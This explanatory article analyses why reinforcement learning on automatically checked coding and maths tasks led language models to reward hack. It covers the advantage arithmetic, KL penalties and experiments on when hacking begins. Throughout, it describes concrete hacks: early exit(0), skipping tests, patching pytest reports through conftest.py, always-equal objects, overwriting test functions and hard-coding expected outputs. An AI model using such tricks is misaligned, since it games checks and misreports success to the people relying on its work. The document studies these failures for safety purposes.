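# Why reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks produced blatant reward hacking: optimization pressure, KL penalties and exploitable checkers

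## What hacks appeared, and what needs explaining?

Reward hacking means getting a high reward while failing the task the reward was meant to measure. The problem is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never completed the course. Language models began to hack rewards around 2025, after developers had started training them on tasks that a program could grade, mostly in mathematics and coding. Some models raised their scores by ending a test run before the tests started, rewriting the tests, or returning the expected answers without computing them.

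These hacks are blatant because anyone who read the whole output would recognise them as cheating. Earlier training on human ratings had mostly produced subtler faults, such as flattery and padding. Researchers disagree about why blatant hacks appeared when they did, partly because developers changed several aspects of training in the same few years.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

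A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict a large body of existing text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, and they call each sampled attempt at a task a rollout. The training loop samples several rollouts for a prompt, scores each one, and changes the model's weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The loop needs no worked solution because it uses only the model's own attempts and their scores.

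A common version of this loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout only with the others in its group, all generated from the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on the reasoning model R1, defines a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout, and a negative one lowers it.

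Suppose a prompt asks for a repair to a function that parses dates. A program runs the tests and pays a reward of 1 if the run reports success and 0 if it does not. The policy produces four rollouts:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A correct repair | 1 | +1 |
| A line that ends the program with a success code before any test runs | 1 | +1 |
| An honest repair that mishandles leap years | 0 | −1 |
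| An honest repair that crashes | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The hack gets the same advantage as the correct repair. The leap-year attempt, which a human reviewer might have called nearly right, gets the same negative advantage as the crash.

If the task is harder and the first rollout fails too, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The hack's advantage rises to about +1.73, while each of the three honest attempts receives about −0.58. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, and a lone success in a group that size has an advantage of about 3.9. If every rollout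 fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Training can therefore reinforce a hack only if it turns up in a sample, but one appearance on a hard task is enough to reinforce it strongly.

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so an update that reinforces a hack also reinforces the rest of the rollout, including any written reasoning before the hack. The algorithm also caps how much a single update can gain from changing a rollout's probability, so a hack normally takes many updates to become dominant. Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes the policy toward reward. It can be measured in steps, rollouts, learning rate, compute or how far the policy moves.

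The standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the responses the policy now produces, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under another model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point called the reference model. The unit is the nat, and a response that has become about 2.7 times as probable contributes one nat. Many training objectives include a KL penalty, which subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. If β is large, a response that the reference model would almost never write needs a lot of extra reward before training will favour it. If β is zero, there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

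### From human ratings to automatic checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard way of producing the rewards in the early 2020s. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and then ran reinforcement learning against its scores. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one response. The team added a KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, in which the policy's scores keep rising but its responses don't get any better.

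*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its recipe keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed positive reward to any response it confirms as correct and zero to any other. Papers call this function a verifier or, as here, a checker. For a mathematics problem, the checker may simply compare the final answer with a stored one, and for a coding problem it runs tests.

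Automatically checked coding tasks have grown elaborate. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers usually build them. They take a reported issue and its eventual fix from a public software project, reset the project's files to their state before the fix, and reward the model if it passes a set of tests that failed before the fix and pass after it. The model works as an agent, calling tools, reading their output, editing files and running commands over many rounds. Its action space, which is everything it can do in an episode, therefore includes far more than writing a reply.

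Passing the tests is only a proxy for a correct fix, and checkers sometimes pass wrong responses. Such a mistake is called an accepted error, or false positive. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) collects examples from recent work: AI judges that accept strings of non-word symbols, test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests, and answer matchers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. One accepted error among thousands of rollouts does little harm, but accepted errors become a problem when training makes them more likely. It also matters a good deal whether the error is a crisp gap, meaning that the checker accepts the same wrong behaviour every time a model tries it.

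DeepSeek used rule-based checkers instead of neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, partly to avoid reward hacking. It wrote that neural reward models are susceptible to hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Checkers that compare answers or run tests seemed safer, which makes the hacks of 2025 more puzzling.

### The hacks of 2025

The most direct evidence comes from a training run at OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a frontier reasoning model whose task was to add functions to a code repository so that all the unit tests (small automated tests of single pieces of a program) passed. Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the agent called `exit(0)`, exploiting a bug that let it leave the environment early without running all the tests.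 In the other, it raised a `SkipTest` exception from functions outside the testing framework, which made the framework skip the tests. The paper reports that training quickly reinforced general hacks like these once they appeared.

Other hacks worked only on particular tasks. Where the tests covered little of the required behaviour, the agent wrote stubs, which are functions with the right names but no real content. OpenAI had barred it from editing the test files, so it altered library functions the tests depended on. It decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. It built its own local version of pandas, a widely used data library, to overwrite the library's verification functions, and it wrote programs that read the test files at runtime to extract the expected values. In one repository it planned to make a function named `verify` always return true. Unlike `exit(0)`,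 which is the same on every task, these hacks depended on details of the particular task, such as whether someone had left a solution file behind.

Anthropic found a milder pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 System Card* reports that the model occasionally resorted to special-casing in agentic coding. Most often it returned the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output. It typically added special cases only after it had tried several general solutions, debugged them and repeatedly failed the tests, and it often labelled the special cases in a code comment. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Its classifiers had detected the same pattern in training transcripts, but the card reports no experiment that trains the model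 without the suspect tasks. Anthropic also stressed that the behaviour was infrequent in normal use.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a catalogue of reward hacks, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, in June 2025. METR tested developers' models on its own tasks and did not observe their training, so its results show that the models already tended to hack, but not where they acquired the tendency. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarises the combined findings of METR and OpenAI: models overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions while a program was running, deleted assertions (the lines in a test that state what must hold), and ended programs early.

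METR's rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task, so a single figure for how often models hacked in 2025 would mostly reflect the choice of tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent attempt at replication, describes the task most open to hacking. The model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a neural network while leaving the resulting weights nearly unchanged. The grading script measures the time and compares the new weights with a baseline, so a model can copy the baseline weights and skip the training. METR reported hacking in almost 100% of runs on this task. But when METR assessed o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, before release, it found attempted hacking in only 1 to 2% of runs across two broad sets of tasks.

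Asking the model to behave made little difference. Rogero reprints METR's figures for one comparison of prompts:

| Instruction in the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| A plea to take no shortcuts, since the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

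The figures don't include the number of runs, so the rise to 95% may well be chance. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the models had merely misunderstood what the task allowed. If misunderstanding were the main cause, a plain instruction not to cheat should have changed the rate much more than it did.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which centres on three hacks from the company's production training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes the same three, all of which target Python's testing tools. One returns an object whose comparison method makes it equal to any expected value. Another calls `os._exit(0)` to end the process before the testing tool pytest reaches an assertion. The third uses `conftest.py`, a configuration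 file that pytest loads automatically, to patch the test report.

The Anthropic team was mainly interested in what else a model learns when it learns to hack, and Rogero reports that deception and sabotage of safety research both rose sharply. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) notes that the model in that study received hints about the hacks in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would find such hacks unaided. Still, early exits turned up at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That points more to a weakness shared by many test set-ups, which treat a clean exit as a sign of success, than to a quirk of one company's model.

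### How this differed from earlier faults

The faults people associate with RLHF look different. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, lists sycophancy, over-apologizing, stock phrases, excess length and needless refusals. Most of these are matters of degree, and someone who reads a single flattering or long-winded answer may see nothing wrong with it or even prefer it. RLHF could also produce obvious failures, such as a policy that repeats one word over and over after being pushed too far against a reward model. But that policy has broken down, whereas an agent that patches its own test report is still working competently toward a passing score.

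Lambert drew a version of this contrast in April 2025, in the Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o3*. In Lambert's account, over-optimization happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, and it has taken a different form in each era of reinforcement learning. When researchers trained simulated robots, the environments were brittle and the tasks unrealistic. In Lambert's example, a half-cheetah cartwheeled forward instead of learning to run. In the RLHF era, the reward functions were poor, and over-optimized models produced gibberish. With verifiable rewards, over-optimization made models "super effective and even weirder".

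The post was an early and perceptive description, but its explanation is uneven. Lambert identifies a flaw in the training for the first two eras, but only the resulting behavior for the third. Elsewhere in the post, Lambert suggests a possible mechanism. The research group Transluce had found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Lambert guessed that a checker had sometimes accepted a fake tool call as real during training, and that after a few such successes the model would keep producing them. OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm this, but the guess has the right form for an explanation because Lambert identifies both a gap in the checker and how training would have exploited it.

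### Candidate causes

Six explanations are in play. The first four concern what developers changed about training, and the other two are rival accounts.

- Longer runs with more rollouts gave training more chances to come across a hack and more updates in which to reinforce it.
- A small KL penalty, or none, let the policy move toward responses that the reference model would almost never have produced.
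- Access to files, tests and commands put the grading process itself within the model's reach.
- Checkers had crisp gaps that rewarded the same wrong behaviour on every attempt, while the mistakes of human raters varied from one rating to the next.
- The pretrained model already cheated at some rate, having learned how from human text, and reinforcement learning only passed the habit on.
- Many training tasks were too hard for the model, so a hack was often the only rollout that earned anything.

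More than one of these can be true. Some are closer to preconditions than to causes. Under RLVR, a hack requires an error that the checker accepts, and a model can rewrite a test only if it has some means of editing it. Others, such as the length of training, might only affect how fast a hack spreads once it exists. The question is which of the changes turned a rare possibility into a problem that several developers and outside testers encountered within a single year.

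The historical record cannot settle that, because the changes arrived together. InstructGPT, in 2022, learned from a reward model under a KL penalty. Its reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, and the policy could only write one reply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 training steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its rewards came from rules, and its KL coefficient was 0.001. The two models therefore appear to differ in the source of reward, the scale of training and the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's coding agents could then also use files and commands. Across these models, blatant hacking rises with every one of these variables, so the dates alone give no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

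Two other trends make this change harder to explain. Models became more capable over the same period, and some of the 2025 hacks, such as decompiling a file to recover a solution, would have been beyond earlier models whatever their training rewarded. But according to Rogero, studies of newer models disagree on whether the more capable ones hack more often. Faults also became easier to count, because a text search can find every `exit(0)` in millions of transcripts but cannot find flattery in the same way. Part of the apparent jump from subtle faults to blatant ones may therefore reflect what developers could detect and report. Better detection can hardly explain all of it, because a 2022 chatbot that wrote one reply per prompt had no test suite to overwrite.

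Separating the causes requires experiments that change one condition at a time. A fair number now exist, and at first sight their results conflict. Li and colleagues divide the recent literature into studies where models inherit their hacking from the base model and studies where reinforcement learning amplifies it. They observe that the set-ups differ too much to identify what decides the outcome. For instance, a result from a small model on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker may not carry over to an agent with a file system and thousands of training steps.

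## Did longer and larger reinforcement learning runs cause the hacks?

Longer reinforcement learning runs could have made hacks easier to discover and reinforced them more strongly. Researchers have studied both effects in small models. But in those experiments, a hack came to dominate a model's behavior in far fewer rollouts than OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, so the size of the run alone can't explain the hacks.

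### How much reinforcement learning grew

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, the model InstructGPT started from. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second.) Part of that 1.6% went to more pretraining, because the team mixed eight pretraining examples into the updates for every episode. The run had 256,000 episodes, split into 500 batches of 512.

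R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, about 21 times as many as InstructGPT, and they could be much longer. InstructGPT's responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek doubled after step 8,200. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours.

DeepSeek was more cautious with learned rewards. The second reinforcement stage of R1 ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. In one of its runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps come to about 205,000 rollouts, slightly fewer than InstructGPT's. The growth in training between InstructGPT in 2022 and R1 in 2025 was therefore not in training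 against a reward model but in training against rules, which DeepSeek considered safe to run for longer. Some of the apparent effect of run length may come from trusting the checker too much.

Budgets disclosed since then point the same way. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a massive shift from scaling up pretraining to running large amounts of reinforcement learning on an already pretrained model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the report of a small project on reasoning in Cantonese, puts its RLVR stage at 1,697 GPU-hours. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327. (The comparison leaves out the original pretraining of the models that the project started from.)

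According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, the coding company Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model to make Composer 1.5. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Both accounts are second-hand. Cursor has since announced a larger model with ten times more total compute, but that figure does not separate reinforcement learning from pretraining.

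Developers may have good reason to lengthen reinforcement learning runs as their compute budgets grow, whatever the effect on hacking. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, dividing fixed compute budgets between pretraining and 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. At small budgets, models did best when most of the compute went to pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. The case for longer runs depends on this pattern holding for much larger models.

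OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training produced the best-documented hacks of 2025, have not published the step counts, number of rollouts or compute for those runs. Nobody outside the companies can therefore plot hacking against run size for these models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as limited.

Compute would be an awkward measure even if developers published it. The larger CantoneseLLM model used 1,223 GPU-hours in its main RLVR phase but took only 300 steps. Generating text took up nearly 87% of a typical step, and a few very long responses caused most of the waiting. Letting a model write longer responses can therefore multiply a run's compute without adding any updates. The number of rollouts is a better indicator of how many chances a model had to come across a hack, and the number and size of the updates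 are a better indicator of how far training could reinforce it.

### How a rare hack becomes common

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) give the clearest small-scale demonstration in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The model is told that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but is never shown the function. If the model writes a function with the same name, that version replaces the real one, so the model can earn the reward with a wrong solution and a test function that passes anything.

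The team wanted the model to learn a hack in training without encouragement from the prompt. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its responses. If each rollout is an independent draw at that rate, the chance of at least one hack or attempt is about 1.4% in the 16 rollouts for one problem, 21% in the 256 rollouts of a full training step, and 90% over ten steps. The first would appear after about 1,100 rollouts on average, or between four and five steps.

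The models found the hack quickly, and reinforcing it took up most of the time. In every observed run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. Each run lasted 200 steps and took around three hours on four GPUs. On evaluation problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but wrote their own test function anyway. Models trained for just as long without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

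The hacking persisted when Wong and colleagues changed the name of the test function at evaluation, drawing from ten similar names, so the models had learned more than a fixed string of code. Some responses defined a function that returned without testing anything. Others printed the results instead of checking them, or tested only the easy examples from the problem statement. When the team reworded the prompt to explain that the function raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate fell to about 21%, so some of the original behaviour may have come from confusion about the function's purpose. But that was a single run, and the hack still became far more common than it had been before training.

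As one attempted remedy, the team used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the updates, so that no wrong solution with a fake test could be reinforced. Attempts to overwrite the test still increased over the run, and the final model hacked 0.9% of the time. This is probably because GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, including the fake test in a response that also solves the problem. Correct solutions can therefore reinforce the habit of overwriting the test, which the model then carries over to problems it can't solve.

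The discovery formula also shows where a bigger run would matter. The table gives the chance that a hack appears at least once in a whole run, assuming its rate stays constant and it is possible in every rollout.

| Rate of the hack at the start | 51,200 rollouts (Qwen3-4B experiment) | 256,000 rollouts (InstructGPT) | 5.3 million rollouts (R1-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
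| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 23% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 2.5% | 41% |

Longer training should widen the range of hacks that models find by adding ones that the starting model almost never tries. Run length hardly affects the discovery of a hack that the starting model tries once in a thousand rollouts. But if the starting model tries a hack only once in a million rollouts, discovery is unlikely in a run at InstructGPT's scale and nearly certain in one at R1-Zero's.

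Longer runs do less to help a model find hacks that work on only one task, such as recovering a solution left in a particular repository, because the chance of finding one depends on the number of attempts at that task. InstructGPT's run had about eight episodes per prompt. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each, or about 26 attempts per question. If 0.09% of attempts find such a hack, the chance of finding it on a given task rises only from 0.7% to 2.3%. A much longer run mostly adds more tasks, which helps with these hacks only if success on one task makes the model more likely to try something similar on others.

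### What sets the timing

Three runs of one recipe can't show which settings make hacking start earlier. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. Most of the runs used the same overwritable test function, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 20 runs, a model could instead earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to the few examples printed in the problem.

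They define hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. They count a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a harmful test function, and they use a different threshold from Wong and colleagues, so the two studies' step numbers are not directly comparable.

Hacking began earlier when there were more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues attribute this to discovery, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. GRPO's advantage formula suggests another reason on hard problems. If every honest attempt fails and one rollout hacks, increasing the group from 16 rollouts to 64 raises the hack's advantage from about 3.9 to 7.9. GRPO averages over the group, so the hack's contribution to the update still falls from about 0.24 to 0.12. But at a starting hack rate of 0.09%, the chance that the group contains a hack rises from 1.4% to 5.6%,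 so the expected push toward hacking roughly doubles.

These results are measured in steps, though, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. Hacking that starts at an earlier step could still start after more rollouts. The experiment shows that larger groups lead to hacking in fewer updates, which is useful for choosing settings, but it does not show that they lead to hacking in fewer rollouts.

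The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had a large effect. The default was 7 × 10^-5, but one recipe for the larger model used 3 × 10^-5, and hacking almost certainly never became dominant in any of that recipe's ten runs. When Deng and colleagues used five of those runs to predict the median onset in the other five, the error was exactly zero, compared with 9% to 45% for every other recipe. They assign the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold, which would explain the exact match. The larger model's runs averaged about 190 steps in this environment, so nobody knows whether hacking would have become dominant later.

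Prompt order is perhaps the most surprising influence on when hacking begins, because changing it leaves the amount of training unchanged. Deng and colleagues compared eight orderings. Sorting the problems from easy to hard, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. With four orderings that they designed to delay hacking and selected with the help of a simulator, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with the four baseline orderings. The selected orderings also gave slightly better honest accuracy, measured before hacking began. They suggest that easy-to-hard sorting leads to early hacking because honest solutions are rare in the block of hard problems at the end, so hacks face little competition there.

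That explanation fits a finding from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda, that adding easier problems to the training set could reduce hacking. The two results are compatible because mixing easy problems with hard ones supplies honest successes throughout training, while putting the easy ones first means those successes have stopped by the time the hard ones begin.

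### Why the starting rate does not predict onset

In Deng and colleagues' runs, how often a model hacked before training did not by itself predict how soon it would reach the threshold, although they cite earlier work at the company Prime Intellect that found the starting rate informative. Some models with a higher starting rate took substantially longer to reach the threshold, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different recipes.

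Chance accounts for some of the spread in when hacking begins. When five real runs of a recipe were used to predict the median onset of another five, the error averaged 23.5% across eight recipes. If a hack is rare, its onset depends a good deal on when the model first happens to produce it and on which problem.

Deng and colleagues' simulator, also called SimHack, shows what else one needs to know. It keeps three probabilities for each training problem: that the model solves it, that it hacks, and that it does something else. At each simulated step it draws outcomes for the selected problems, weights them by something close to GRPO's advantage, and adjusts the log-odds of solving and hacking on every problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the adjustment is:

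new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

The offset is how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting value, and η scales with the learning rate. The term A strengthens or weakens a change that has already happened. The term b adds a new push, which can come from an outcome on a different problem. The simulator learns to compute A and b from records of real runs.

SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset of hacking for eight recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, probably in part because a hundred simulated runs average out more of the noise. SimHack's accuracy suggests that the way hacking spreads from one problem to another strongly affects when it takes off. Two models that hack equally often at the start can differ in which problems they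 hack, and hacks on some problems may encourage hacking elsewhere much more than hacks on others.

In the runs with printed examples, wrong solutions that passed the examples were fairly common from the start and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. For example, on one of the problems that SimHack ranked as most likely to spread hacking, a rollout returned the expected numbers for three particular grid sizes and zero for everything else. Hard-coding plausibly spread because it works the same way on any problem with visible examples, whereas a flawed algorithm that happens to pass helps only on that problem.

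### When hacks outgrow correct solutions

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, approach the matter mathematically. They hold an imperfect checker fixed, assume that it accepts every correct response, and treat training as a smooth climb toward higher reward with no sampling noise. Responses then fall into three groups: correct, hacked (accepted but wrong) and rejected. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct responses. Its rate of change is:

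dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(h − g) · (g − n) + q|h − g|²]

Here p is the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q, the hacked share, is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. The vectors h, g and n are directions in the space of the model's weights. A small step along h raises the log-probability of hacks fastest, and g and n do the same for correct and rejected responses. When the bracket is positive, hacks become more common relative to correct responses. The factor in front is largest when the checker accepts half of all responses and shrinks to zero when it accepts everything or nothing, because every response then gets the same reward.

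Moya and colleagues call the second term in the bracket "hack bias". Hacks contribute to the reward in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. This term is never negative and is tiny when hacks are rare.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when training that makes the model better at solving problems also makes hacks more likely relative to correct solutions. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, for example, rewarding the model for correct code with its own test function attached may also have made it more likely to write a test function that passes wrong code. Leakage can also be negative, when learning to solve problems makes hacks relatively less likely. If it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

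In the simplest case, a model has one prompt and three possible responses (one correct, one hacked and one rejected), each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and |h − g|² is 2, so the bracket becomes 2q − 1. The hack gains on the correct response only if it is already the more common of the two. A hack that starts at 0.09% would therefore fall further behind on any prompt where correct responses were more common, and more training would widen the gap.

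Real models share their weights across prompts, so this case doesn't describe them fully, but it helps explain the experiments. A rare hack can become more common only if honest success is even rarer on some prompts or there is positive leakage from other prompts. Hard problems meet the first condition, which is why their placement in the training order can matter so much. In the equation, the sign of the bracket determines whether hacking grows or shrinks at each moment, so hacking doesn't grow simply because training continues. That sign can change as the model does.

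Moya and colleagues confirmed that the outcome depends on starting conditions in contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy makes one choice and receives one reward. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout the recorded run. When they made up 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell. When they made up 10%, both reward and correctness improved. Reward can only go up under this kind of training, so a rising reward curve didn't help distinguish these cases.

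They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the team had taught the model the hack beforehand, the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have discovered it, but it does show how little reinforcement learning a model can need to favor a hack it already knows.

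The paper also proves that the checker's feedback alone cannot reveal wrong responses that the checker accepts. Suppose two worlds have the same prompts, starting model and checker, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training never uses actual correctness, so the logs from both worlds have the same statistical distribution, including every reward, probability and gradient. Any alarm based only on those logs would go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no method that relies only on the logs can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

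This is less of an obstacle for blatant hacks, because a person who reads `exit(0)` in a transcript and recognises it as cheating is using knowledge from outside the checker, which the theorem does not account for. Even partial outside knowledge helped a great deal in the digit task. When the team revealed the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted responses and used it to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% correct. But a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell that onset has passed, and may keep training well beyond it.

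### Does hacking need a very long run?

In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model began hacking after roughly 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about ten times as many. By that count, RLHF runs in 2022 were already long enough for a model to learn a blatant hack, provided that the hack was easy to find and earned a reward. Very large runs are therefore not a general requirement for blatant hacking, and it is hard to defend the claim that it appeared in 2025 simply because training had become long enough.

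The objection has limits, however. Wong and colleagues set out to build an environment in which a small, affordable model would hack, so 80 to 100 steps is not typical for the checkers that developers use. Their prompt names the function that the model has to overwrite, and one short trick works on every problem. They also trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) at a learning rate of 7 × 10^-5, more than twenty times the rate DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero. The two rates are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek doesn't describe using LoRA, but the number of rollouts doesn't fully measure optimization pressure. Some of the hacks at OpenAI, such as building a substitute version of pandas, also require many correct actions in a row. A starting model might produce one of those so rarely that only a very long run would sample it.

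A long run is not enough to make hacking widespread either. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The checker may still have accepted wrong answers on some tasks, but these did not displace correct answers in general. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, removing the loophole cut the final hacking rate from 79% to about 0% with the same model, problems and number of steps. Using a perfect detector to penalise every hack had the same effect. Because these comparisons hold the length of training fixed, they are better evidence about what causes hacking than the historical trend, in which many things changed at once.

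The kind of fault also depends on which behavior is rewarded. In their later paper, Wong and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B in two other exploitable environments, where it learned to flatter in medical chat and to invent facts when writing biographies. Hacking rates in these environments were 70% to 100% with simple baseline monitors, and improved monitors reduced them to 0%. So reinforcement learning on a small model can produce the subtle faults associated with RLHF as readily as blatant ones, and greater optimization pressure does not by itself turn subtle faults into blatant ones.

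Greater optimization pressure, from more rollouts per step or larger updates, clearly makes hacking start sooner. In a run of fixed length, that can determine whether anyone sees hacking at all. The recipe with the lower learning rate would count as safe in a table of final hacking rates, but it had the same loophole as the others and may only have been slower. In any such study, a run that ends before hacking starts looks the same as one in which it would never have started.

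Optimization pressure can also affect whether a hack ever occurs, mainly because more rollouts give the model more chances to discover it. If the starting model would produce a hack once in a million rollouts, it probably won't appear in a short run but probably will in a long one. After that, how common the hack becomes depends on how often honest attempts succeed and how far success on one problem carries over to others. For learned reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality fell further as optimization became stronger.

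Longer and larger reinforcement learning runs therefore probably made hacking appear sooner and let models find rarer hacks. The experiments so far support the claim about speed much better than the one about rare hacks, because Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used loopholes that models could find within a few hundred steps. A proper test of the claim about rare hacks would need a loophole that the starting model exploits perhaps once in a million rollouts, and several runs of very different lengths on the same tasks.

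## What does a KL penalty do to a model that can cheat?

A long training run can make a rare hack common only if the training objective lets the policy change that much. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In theory, a strong enough penalty keeps a rare hack rare. But the penalty doesn't distinguish a hack from a correct answer that earns the same reward, so it also limits how common rare correct answers can become.

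### The best policy under a penalty

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With a reward r(x, y) and a coefficient β, training tries to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that does best on this objective. Fix the prompt and treat the probability of each response as a free variable, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

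r(y) − β · (ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into one constant, gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum is unique. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the objective as β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest only when π equals π*.

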